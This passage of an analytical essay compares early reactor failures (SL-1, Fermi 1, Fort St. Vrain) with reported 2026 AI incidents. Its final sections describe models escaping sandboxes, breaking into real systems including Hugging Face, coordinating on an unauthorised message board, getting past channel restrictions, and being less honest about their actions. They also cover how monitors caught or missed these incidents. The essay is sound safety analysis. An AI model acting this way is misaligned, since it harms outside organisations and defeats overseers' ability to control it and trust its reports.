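Before approving the devices, NRC reviewers asked what would happen if one came loose, a question that nobody seems to have asked about Fermi 1's zirconium liner. The owner calculated that a loose device could block only part of one of the four openings in a region's valve. The safety analysis already covered the far worse case of the valve closing completely. The reviewers also considered broken pins and earthquakes. According to Copinger and Moses, the fuel-handling machine dropped one of these devices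 onto the top of the core in November 1981 because of a logic error in its control computer, but no fuel was damaged.

Tests in late 1980 reached 70% power without fluctuations, and in March 1981 the NRC allowed the staff to go higher. They raised the power quickly in steps of about 3%, including under conditions that had produced fluctuations before. In November they briefly reached 100%, and the fluctuations did not return.

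A milder effect remained when the pressure drop reached 3.7 to 4.0 psi. Blocks sometimes shifted once, by a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm) or less, without moving back and forth. Helium temperatures then fell in several regions at the edge of the core and generally rose in the middle. In seven regions on the north-west side, cool helium was also reaching the thermocouples and making them read low, which could hide fuel that was too hot.

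The owner proposed calculating the outlet temperature of each of those seven regions from a similar region on the opposite side of the core:

T = T_in + ΔT_c × (P/P_c) × (F_c/F) × S

Here T_in is the temperature of the helium entering the core, and ΔT_c is the measured temperature rise in the comparison region. P and P_c are the calculated relative powers of the two regions, F and F_c are their flows, and S corrects for any difference in their numbers of columns. Suppose the helium in the comparison region warms by 670°F. If the edge region has the same flow and number of columns but 90% of the power, its helium should warm by 603°F. If the thermocouple in the edge region showed a higher temperature than the formula gave, operators had to use the thermocouple's value.

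The method was a workaround that relied on flows the staff inferred from valve positions. But using the higher temperature was cautious, and the NRC accepted the approach in October 1982. It also agreed that the remaining shifts did not justify holding the plant at 70% power.

### What worked

Much of the reactor behaved as its designers had intended. Walker, of the Public Service Company, reported in a 1975 paper that tests at up to 2% power had confirmed the core's predicted characteristics.

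Production fuel also performed well in a test at 825 to 1,250°C, which Scott and Harmon (1977) describe in *Irradiation Performance of Fort St. Vrain High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Fuel*. The test exposed the fuel to 18% more fast neutrons than the highest exposure planned for the plant. Copinger and Moses class only three events at the plant between 1981 and 1989 as fuel failures or anomalies, and judge that none was a safety hazard. One was the dropped constraint device.

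By October 1981 the staff had found a crack running through two stacked blocks of the graphite around the fuel. The owner and General Atomic attributed it to high stresses at the faces between regions. Load tests showed that such cracks hardly affected the blocks' strength.

Workers received little radiation. In the plant's early years, their combined dose never exceeded 10 rem a year. *Safety Evaluation Report for Decommissioning of Fort St. Vrain* (Pittiglio, 1992) gives an estimate of 433 rem for the combined dose to everyone involved in dismantling the plant, compared with a generic estimate of 1,400. This comparison makes the design look somewhat better than it was, because the plant was less contaminated partly because it had run so little.

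The core also gave operators time. The NRC noted that it responded slowly to upsets because it produced little power for its size, and that its ceramic materials gave the fuel a wide margin before failure. But Moses and Lanning warn that a long loss of helium circulation could substantially damage the fuel. If circulation failed at full power and stayed off, operators had two hours to start depressurizing the vessel.

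### Output, costs and closure

Pittiglio reports that the plant produced the equivalent of about 447 days at full power after commercial operation began in July 1979. It shut down permanently 3,701 days after the start of that month, so it produced about 12% of its potential output. The Los Angeles Times' *'Lemon' of A-Plants Near Denver Closed Voluntarily* (1989) gives a similar figure of one-eighth since 1976, and Matthew Wald's essay on the plant's closure gives 14%. Wald notes that early pressurised water reactors commonly reached around 60%.

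The temperature fluctuations account for little of this shortfall. A plant limited to 70% power could still produce 70% of its potential output by running all year, but Fort St. Vrain was often shut down.

In September 1986 the plant was removed from the company's rate base, the investment on which a regulated utility may earn a return from its customers. The next month, its maximum power was cut to 82% because of a new analysis of emergency cooling. In December 1988 the company told the NRC that it would close the plant early for economic reasons. It planned to stop operating it by the end of June 1990.

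The final shutdown came sooner, on 18 August 1989, when the staff stopped the reactor to repair a stuck pair of control rods. They then found numerous cracks in the steam generators' ringheaders, the pipes that collect steam from the tubes. On 29 August the board confirmed that the plant would not restart. The Decommissioning Collaborative's *Fort St. Vrain* says that the cracks caused the closure and dates their discovery to 1988. The NRC's chronology shows that the decision to close the plant came before the cracks were found, and that the cracks brought the closure forward by about ten months.

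Pittiglio writes that the company could have fixed the rod drives and the ringheaders, but only at significant cost and delay. New fuel was also prohibitively expensive because no other plant used it, and the reactor produced too little electricity for what it cost to run.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the company had invested about $175 million and expected decommissioning to cost another $233 million. By 1992 the decommissioning estimate was $157.5 million. The Electricity Forum's *Colorado residents pay off nuclear plant decommission bill* reports that state regulators let the company charge customers $1 a month from 1993 to recover $125 million. The company's later owner spent $283 million converting the plant to natural gas and reopened it in 2001. These figures do not separately show what the supplier, General Atomic, spent on the plant's problems.

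### A safety failure or an economic one?

When six pairs of control rods stayed out of the core in June 1984, equipment that protects people did not work, which is a safety failure whether or not anyone is hurt. The plant's closure was an economic decision, made because its electricity was not worth what it cost to produce. Water contributed to both by damaging the rod drives and keeping the plant out of service. The temperature fluctuations mainly caused delays and testing for the owner. A 1979 inspection found that they had not damaged the core, and after 1981 the constraint devices had solved the problem.

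Wald argues that the country gave up on the design too soon and should have tried again with a better helium circulator. The plant had been in commercial service for ten years when it closed, not the 18 months he gives, and that was a long trial for one utility to pay for. His stronger argument is that closing the plant spared Colorado's customers further expense, while the benefits of a second, improved plant would have gone largely to future users elsewhere. The fuel's performance also supports him, since it suggests that the design's worst faults were in replaceable machinery. But the owner of the country's only such plant had little reason to finance another attempt by itself.

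## Whether the failures were unknowable, overlooked or ignored

Wald's case for building a second Fort St. Vrain rests partly on the common idea that running a new machine teaches engineers things they could not have worked out beforehand. For a failure at SL-1, Fermi 1 or Fort St. Vrain to support this idea, it must have been missing from the analysis, impossible to find through more analysis or testing, and revealed by running the plant.

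### Testing the claim

The analysis missed only parts of these failures. Fermi 1's designers had planned for melted fuel, and Fort St. Vrain's had planned for a large inflow of water. At SL-1 the training procedure limited hand lifts of a control rod to four inches, so someone knew that a longer lift was dangerous. The analysts had not foreseen the cause of the melt at Fermi 1 or the slow effects of small amounts of water at Fort St. Vrain. They seem to have entirely missed the loss of SL-1's boron strips, the water hammer in its vessel, and the movement of Fort St. Vrain's core.

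The failures were mostly knowable with methods available when the reactors were designed. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that, after fuel melted at Fermi 1, calculations and laboratory experiments were enough to work out the loss of flow. Engineers could have used the same methods in 1959 if someone had asked what a loose sheet would do. At SL-1, the standard formula for the reactor period was enough to show the danger of the central rod. Engineers later studied the movement of Fort St. Vrain's core with scale models, which they could have built in the 1960s.

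The premise is more plausible in the weaker form that no affordable programme can examine every possible combination of failures. For a plant with 1,000 important parts, analysts would have to consider 1,000 single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The Fermi 1 melt would have been among the single failures, because one loose part was enough to cause it. The failed scram at Fort St. Vrain in June 1984 involved a combination of a faulty transformer sensor, an interrupted water supply, a disturbed helium seal, a frozen trap and rusty motor bearings.

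The third premise, that operation revealed the fault, is true of the core movements and water damage at Fort St. Vrain. It fits the SL-1 explosion poorly, because the reactor had operated for more than two years with a central rod that could destroy it, and nothing in that time showed the crews how violent the result would be. Operation can also give false reassurance. Six years after Fort St. Vrain first went critical, Burnette and Baldwin found no measurable harm from impurities in the helium, but control rods began to fail in scrams less than two years later.

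### Classifying the failures

In the table below, "unknown" means nobody is recorded as having identified the problem. "Known but discounted" means people with authority over the plant knew of the problem and judged it minor or manageable. "Known locally" means the people who saw the problem did not report it to those who could judge its importance. Some failures changed class as the staff learned more.

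| Failure | Class | Could a feasible study or test have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1: boron strips came off | Unknown until 1959, then known but discounted | Probably, by exposing sample strips to hot water and radiation |
| SL-1: control rods stuck | Known locally and not passed on | In part, since nobody found the cause of most cases |
| SL-1: central rod free to rise too far | Known but discounted | Yes, with a simple calculation |
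| SL-1: water hammer | Unknown | Possibly, if someone had first assumed a violent excursion |
| Fermi 1: zirconium sheet blocked the coolant | Unknown | Yes, by asking what a loose sheet would do |
| Fort St. Vrain: water passed the circulator seals | Known but discounted | The route, yes, but probably not the frequency |
| Fort St. Vrain: rod drives corroded | Unknown until 1982, then known but discounted | Probably, by running the drives in moist helium |
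| Fort St. Vrain: core regions moved | Unknown | Possibly, with a scale model of the loose columns |

Several of these entries are debatable. The Fermi 1 failure is better described as "overlooked" than "unknown", because the question its designers missed was so simple. The corrosion at Fort St. Vrain is also borderline. *Summary of Operational Experience for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Brust, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) confirms that early designers of gas-cooled reactors were thinking mainly about graphite, but engineers already knew that steel rusts.

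All the SL-1 entries except the water hammer could arguably be classed as "known". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) Board concluded that people within the contractor's organisation and the AEC's operating arm knew about every factor the Board had listed as a possible contributor. But that knowledge was spread among a night crew, a project manager and an office in Washington, and it was of little use until someone put it together.

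Some possible study could have found each of the eight failures. The water hammer and the core movements come closest to being unknowable, because an engineer would have needed to suspect something unusual before designing the right test.

### Rickover's academic reactors

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the development of nuclear submarines, had described this kind of trouble before any of the three plants existed. *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953) contrasts an "academic" reactor, now often called a "paper reactor", with a practical one. The academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, needs little development, and exists only as a study. A practical reactor is under construction, late, expensive, heavy and complicated, and it needs "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", especially corrosion.

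His example was a plausible design with uranium rods in water at 600°F (316°C), each tonne of fuel yielding at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat. No such fuel had yielded more than 4,000. Eight years of work had not produced a really satisfactory cladding even for water at 200°F, and at 600°F bare uranium reacted violently with the water.

Trouble at the three plants started where Rickover had said it would, in "apparently trivial items" such as thin welded strips, screws, seals and bearings. The Army wanted SL-1 to be small, light and simple, so its designers also had to aim for several of the qualities he attributed to academic reactors.

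But Rickover was writing about effort and responsibility, and did not claim that such problems were beyond analysis. He thought that people who had to build a reactor would be forced to solve them. According to an editor's note to the memo, fuel in hot, high-pressure water now reaches burnups above 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne. SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain were all practical reactors in his sense by the time they failed, so building a plant exposes only some of its faults. Rickover also had a practical programme of his own to defend against rival proposals.

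### Failures that combine

The sociologist Perrow (1981) gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, about the partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979. He argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal", meaning inevitable, though he thought they were rare. His later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, names two properties that make a system prone to them. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that one failure quickly causes others.

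Three Mile Island was his model case. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow believed that adding safety devices makes a system more complex and can itself cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique of his theory, recounts the zirconium blockage at Fermi 1 as an example. It accepts that redundant devices can do harm but objects that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. The objection is persuasive, because a mechanical stop on SL-1's central rod would have made that plant safer without creating new interactions, as would inlets at Fermi 1 that a flat sheet could not cover. But the objection is a little unfair to Perrow's later summary,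 which also proposes redesigning dangerous systems so that their parts interact more simply and failures spread less easily.

The Fermi 1 melt shows that a safety device can do harm, but it is a poor example of a normal accident because a single loose part was enough to cause it. Perrow calls this kind of event a component failure accident and considers it preventable.

The failed scram at Fort St. Vrain fits his theory better, since one frozen trap affected both the rod drives and the vessel's pressure. But the plant was not tightly coupled in every respect, because more than ten hours passed between the electrical fault and the scram. Similar disturbances also let in water repeatedly, whereas a freak combination of faults should rarely happen twice.

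### Warnings that became routine

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, summarises her "normalisation of deviance" as the gradual acceptance of warning signals. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had not behaved as their designers expected, and engineers came to accept this over successive flights. Shields, in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales*, describes the same pattern before both of NASA's shuttle disasters. Each decision seemed routine on its own, and people could see only in retrospect how far the decisions had taken them.

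The sticking of SL-1's control rods closely fits the description "ignored", because the crews repeated failed drop tests until the rods passed and came to treat the problem as a familiar nuisance.

Perrow adds a reason why such warnings do not spread. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling water too early because they misread a rise in pressure. The reactor was at only 9% power and the core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's builder, wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo stalled in the customer service division. The company sent out the warning right after operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

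Perrow does not think that anyone involved neglected their job. The division had other urgent work, and American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. If every organisation forwarded every worry, nobody could find the important ones. This is a fair defence of a busy office hundreds of miles away, but a weaker one for SL-1, where the contractor's supervisors worked at the site and could read the log that recorded the sticking rods.

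### Well-founded beliefs that prove wrong

Vaughan assumes there was a deviation to notice. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that sometimes there is none. He defines an epistemic accident as one caused by a technical assumption that turns out to be wrong, even though people had good reasons to hold it beforehand.

His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot (5.5-metre) strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. The designers expected fatigue cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and they had divided the aircraft's skin with straps meant to stop any tear at 40 inches. They pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and no major cracks appeared. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, whereas the airliner was 19 years old and had flown in salty air with badly bonded joints. Tiny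 cracks along a row of its rivets suddenly joined into one.

Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains why better testing cannot remove the problem completely. Any number of factors might affect how a machine behaves, but testers can reproduce only some of them. They have to decide which ones matter by using the same theories they are trying to test.

Of the failures at the three plants, the core movements at Fort St. Vrain best match Downer's idea of an epistemic accident. Peach Bottom and the low-power tests had given good reasons for confidence, but neither reproduced the conditions that moved the core. The fluctuations also fit what Downer expects of epistemic accidents, which is that they are more likely in more innovative designs, recur until engineers understand them, and teach something useful.

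Nobody had good grounds to believe that lifting SL-1's central rod a long way was safe. At Fermi 1, nobody seems to have examined the assumption that the zirconium would stay in place.

Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist because some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-supported beliefs can be false. This makes it very likely that some accidents are epistemic, but it does not prove that any particular accident is. Downer admits that all epistemic accidents look foreseeable afterwards and that he has no simple rule for telling them apart from other accidents. He also recognises that people could use the idea to escape blame, and thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors.

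### Ordinary mismanagement

On the rival view, the failures resulted from careless work or a known fault that somebody ignored, not from anything special about new technology, and competent managers would have prevented the damage. Downer traces the academic version of this view to the British sociologist Barry Turner, who found in the 1970s that unheeded warnings had preceded the disasters he studied. Other researchers later studied organisations with unusually good records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, to find out what they did differently.

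Much of the evidence supports this view. SL-1's boron strips had incomplete cladding, a piece of loose wire scored a bearing at Fort St. Vrain, and staff there switched off a trip that would have kept water out. Brust and colleagues reviewed sodium-cooled reactors in several countries and also found many leaks caused by poor weld design and quality control. Perrow himself writes that preventable component failures are vastly more common than what he calls normal accidents.

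Mismanagement explains the SL-1 failure better than the limits of knowledge do. By December 1960, operation had revealed that the reactor was losing boron and its control rods were sticking, but the people in charge did not stop it. Mismanagement explains much less about the fluctuations in Fort St. Vrain's core. Better managers might have measured them sooner, but they had no warning before October 1977.

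Wald notes that the difficulties at Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain came more from materials than from reactor physics, which helps to reconcile the two views. The physics calculations were fairly reliable from the beginning because critical experiments could check them cheaply. How long a strip, screw or bearing would last in service depended on workmanship and years of exposure, which a short test could not capture. Careful quality control can therefore prevent many surprises in a new plant, but it does not help designers predict the rest.

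### The advantage of hindsight

Anyone who knows how an accident ended can pick out the clues that pointed to it. Perrow gives the example of a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia, which federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release in 1985. They returned after the release, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

One way to limit this bias is to count something as a warning only if people at the time recorded it as a concern or changed what they were doing because of it. SL-1's sticking rods and loss of boron both qualify, since the superintendent ordered extra exercises for the rods two weeks before the explosion and the staff added cadmium to compensate for the lost boron. The odd temperatures at Fermi 1 also qualify because they led the staff to rearrange the fuel. At Fort St. Vrain, two pairs of control rods failed to insert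 during a scram two years before six pairs failed to do so.

No surviving document from 1959 objects to Fermi 1's zirconium liner, so the judgement that its designers should have seen the danger depends on how obvious it looks in hindsight. Nobody has counted how many other parts of the reactor would look equally suspicious if they had failed instead.

A warning can precede an accident without being a good predictor of one. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without looking for plants that ran safely under the same conditions. It is hard to say how alarming SL-1's record of stuck rods was without knowing how often rods stuck in other reactors of the period.

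### Reactors that ran well

A more basic limitation of the three plants as evidence is that they are famous because they failed. The proportion of failures among cases selected by outcome does not show how often new reactors fail in general.

Other new designs did much better. EBR-II, a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Idaho, succeeded EBR-I, whose core partly melted in 1955. Brust and colleagues list EBR-II as running from 1961 to 1994. In tests in 1986, its operators disabled the automatic scram and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, which lowered its reactivity, and the reactor shut itself down undamaged. The designers had correctly predicted this, and few people would have risked the tests without their analysis.

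The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge ran from 1965 to 1969 with its uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt. It differed even more from earlier reactors than Fermi 1 did, and it worked reliably. When engineers examined it afterwards, they found unexpected shallow cracks in the metal that had touched the fuel salt and traced them to tellurium, a fission product. The cracks did no harm during the four years of operation.

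Small surprises seem to be common in new designs. Brust and colleagues write that engineers underestimated core temperatures at both the German AVR and the Japanese HTTR, and that tests used up more of the fatigue life of parts at Peach Bottom and the AVR than anyone had allowed for. Beck and Pincock drew 68 lessons from seven gas-cooled reactors, some from successes.

To find out how often new designs have serious failures, someone would need a complete list of those designs and a fixed definition of "serious". Published lists are not always complete. For example, the table of 14 sodium-cooled reactors in Brust and colleagues' summary leaves out Fermi 1. Three selected failures can show that certain problems occur and how they occur, but not whether they affect one new design in three or one in thirty.

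### What a clean record can establish

A plant that has run without an accident offers some evidence of safety, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per reactor-year. The probability of having none in n reactor-years is then

P = e^(−λn)

Setting this probability to 5% gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or almost exactly 3/n, as the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

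| Reactor-years without an accident | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Equivalent to one accident every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 20 | 0.15 | 6 to 7 years |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

An accident-free record sets only an upper limit on the accident rate, and the true rate may be far lower. SL-1 had run for about two years and five months when it exploded, so its record until then was compatible with more than one accident a year. In a 1981 article, Perrow expected about 16 serious accidents or near misses in the industry's next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25. At that rate, a plant would have a 45% chance of running for 20 years without one.

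A new plant is usually in a worse position than the formula implies, because the formula treats all years as alike. Fermi 1 had been critical for about three years when its fuel melted, but it had run above 1 MW for only about nine months of that time. Counting only those nine months gives an upper bound of four accidents a year. Fort St. Vrain's early operation gave almost no information about core movements that required a stronger flow of helium. At SL-1 the accident rate was probably rising as the core deteriorated, so the first year was a poor guide to the third.

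A common target for reactors is less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating that from a clean record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 plants accumulates only 3,000 in three decades, and that experience applies to a new design only as far as it resembles the old ones. Regulators therefore have to rely on analysis for the rarest and worst accidents. Operation can expose faults that appear every few months or years, such as Fort St. Vrain's leaking seals, and a builder can find those before copying the design.

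### Fast approval of new designs

These limits matter to a current dispute in the United States, where the government wants new kinds of reactor built quickly. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on applications to build and run new reactors. It also called for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested and shown to work safely. For those designs, the commission would review only the risks that the tests had not addressed. The order also directed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to concentrate on truly novel issues. A companion order set up a programme in which the Department of Energy itself authorises test reactors outside its laboratories.

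Supporters of new reactors can argue that running small plants early is the best way to find the faults that analysts miss. Wald expects new designs to have unforeseen problems with equipment and materials, including some that cause long shutdowns, and thinks it would be premature to judge a design by its first months. He wants the government to stay involved until a design succeeds commercially. He says X-energy and TerraPower plan to go straight to full-scale plants with federal support, while Kairos Power is building a series of models and testing one component after another, an approach he calls atypical for the industry.

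The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics object that the orders weaken independent oversight. The history of SL-1, which the AEC both promoted and oversaw, gives this objection some weight. Downer's work supports a different criticism, that a short trial of a small reactor would add little certainty about reactor safety. He argues that governments already expect more certainty than any test or model can provide.

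Both sides have reason to want test reactors, but for different purposes. A few months of operation can show that the pumps, seals and instruments work together, which would have been valuable at Fort St. Vrain. It cannot justify skipping a review of rare accidents, and it gives little evidence of how a larger version of the plant would behave. The faster route is therefore easiest to defend when the commercial reactor closely matches the tested one in size, power and materials, and the test ran at full power long enough for parts to wear.

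## What the reactor cases imply for first-of-a-kind AI systems

AI developers also have to judge how much a small trial shows about a larger system. Given a task, their newest language models work as agents, writing and running code and using other software for hours or days without a person directing each step. A new model has no operating record, and in 2026 the records of earlier models were a poor guide to how new ones would behave.

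The reactor cases suggest an argument about how to introduce such systems. It has four premises, and the last is also the conclusion.

1. Testing before release leaves some serious failures unfound.
2. Some of these failures appear only in operation.
3. Developers can keep a system's first operation small, watched and reversible.
4. Developers should therefore have to justify each increase in scale before they make it.

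Incidents in 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, allow a direct test of it.

### Failures that testing missed

Before Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it tests the model's hacking ability by having it break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models broke into real organisations' systems during some of these exercises because an outside partner's test environment had an unintended open internet connection. Anthropic had expected the models to stay inside a simulated network, and their instructions told them they had no internet access.

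Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents when they happened. The company began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company's own systems might never have caught it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed.

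The most worrying incident involved a model called Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as the explanation. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the model from points in the recorded session and added hints that its surroundings were real. The hints made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

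Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users want. Anthropic had never set a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the network was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

Part of the difficulty was that the incidents were rare. The first three comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts searched. At that average rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of showing none, and it would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These estimates are rough, because the true rate depended on the model and the set-up, and four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise.

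The obvious objection is that Anthropic's testing was poor, so its case is weak evidence about what good testing could do. Checking for an open connection is routine, and the company had already described milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models. Tests can also work. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of test results. As with the reactors, someone who asked the right question could have found most of these faults beforehand.

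The premise still holds because it is only that testing leaves failures unfound, not that no test could find them. Better tests should find more of them, but how many more is unclear, since Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. In another paper, described in November in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests may miss what happens as a conversation develops.

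### Failures that appeared in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which the company first gave to a limited number of staff. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to report its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website, as the task's public rules required.

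OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, but staff monitoring the model noticed it. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions, because a sequence of steps could be unacceptable even if each step seemed acceptable. It then restored limited access.

The failure that became public was much larger. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It expected each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They used the service to exchange messages, reach the internet, and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

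In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did had often received impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

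OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening. An internal team saw messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. They had the shared service rebuilt and the tests restarted, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not raise its own alarm until 19 July, 68 days after the first known message between agents.

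These accidents happened during tests, as did the EBR-I meltdown. Reactor licensing could treat the loading of fuel as the start of operation, but an agent that can access real computers is already operating during testing. "Operation" in the second premise therefore has to include training and evaluation, which means that release is too late for a developer to justify a system.

A critic could reply that these failures could have been found without operating the systems. Kasirzadeh had already warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) that companies were neglecting the risk from collections of models acting together. People at OpenAI had seen the behaviour in May. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. SL-1's crews similarly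 failed to report the reactor's sticking rods.

Simulation might also have been enough to find these failures. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulated exercises, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. But Anthropic modelled some of those exercises on the Hugging Face incident, so its researchers knew what to look for. The second premise holds in a modest form. These failures were first revealed by running systems, although feasible tests could have found them.

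Released products may behave differently, because OpenAI had removed many of its usual protections for the July tests. When it later restored the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

### Keeping first operation small

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a cautious start. In August the company decided that the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Each part of the work could resume only once it had moved to stricter security.

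OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that it was starting with a limited set of organisations and would open the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI also limited what the model would do, so the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

A limited release is useful as a trial only if the developer waits for its results, and a few days is a short time to learn anything. Fermi 1 spent more than two years below 1 MW, and Anthropic needed months to discover some of its incidents. OpenAI had run Astra internally before releasing it, which helps, but a limited release that ends on a planned date can do little to reveal failures that take longer to notice.

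### Watching it

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September another agent reached the internet during training, this time through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

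This is a large improvement on the 68 days in the summer. OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its new monitoring and got an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The company knew about the July incident when it improved its monitoring, whereas the September case was new, so the September case is better evidence of how the system might handle the next one.

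Monitoring works only where it is switched on. OpenAI had invested heavily in reading its models' reasoning but did not read it during the July tests. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Its filters against help with biological weapons also failed to cover chats with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report.

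People can also dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes rejected warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, much as Fort St. Vrain's staff blamed moisture detectors that turned out to be full of water. One monitor that Anthropic tried, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the network as simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened caught the incident reliably.

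### Reversing it

Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, which reactor owners could not do with a damaged core. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

OpenAI went further and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and welcomes the decision, while noting that less than a month had passed since the previous release.

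This counts against Judge Edgerton's fear about Fermi 1, that a developer will always release what it has paid to build. But it was an easier test than Fermi 1 would have been, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and hoped to reuse the same base model, while the owners of an unlicensed reactor would have had little left to sell.

Withdrawing a model does not undo everything it has done. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting that its long-running model had made. By then other people had seen it, and six successive record entries in the same contest credited it, including one by an Anthropic model. The result was a harmless improvement in training small models, but stolen data or working attack software would spread in the same way.

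The third premise is therefore true of what developers can do if they accept some delay, but in 2026 they often fell short of it. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objects that learning step by step may fail in exactly the most dangerous situation, when a model's abilities jump, and better practice may not remove this limit. Similarly, SL-1's earlier operation had given no indication of how violent its explosion would be.

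### Who has to justify more scale

The fourth premise puts the burden of proof on the developer, who usually meets it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on industries that have long used safety cases and defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) accepts that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, and admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

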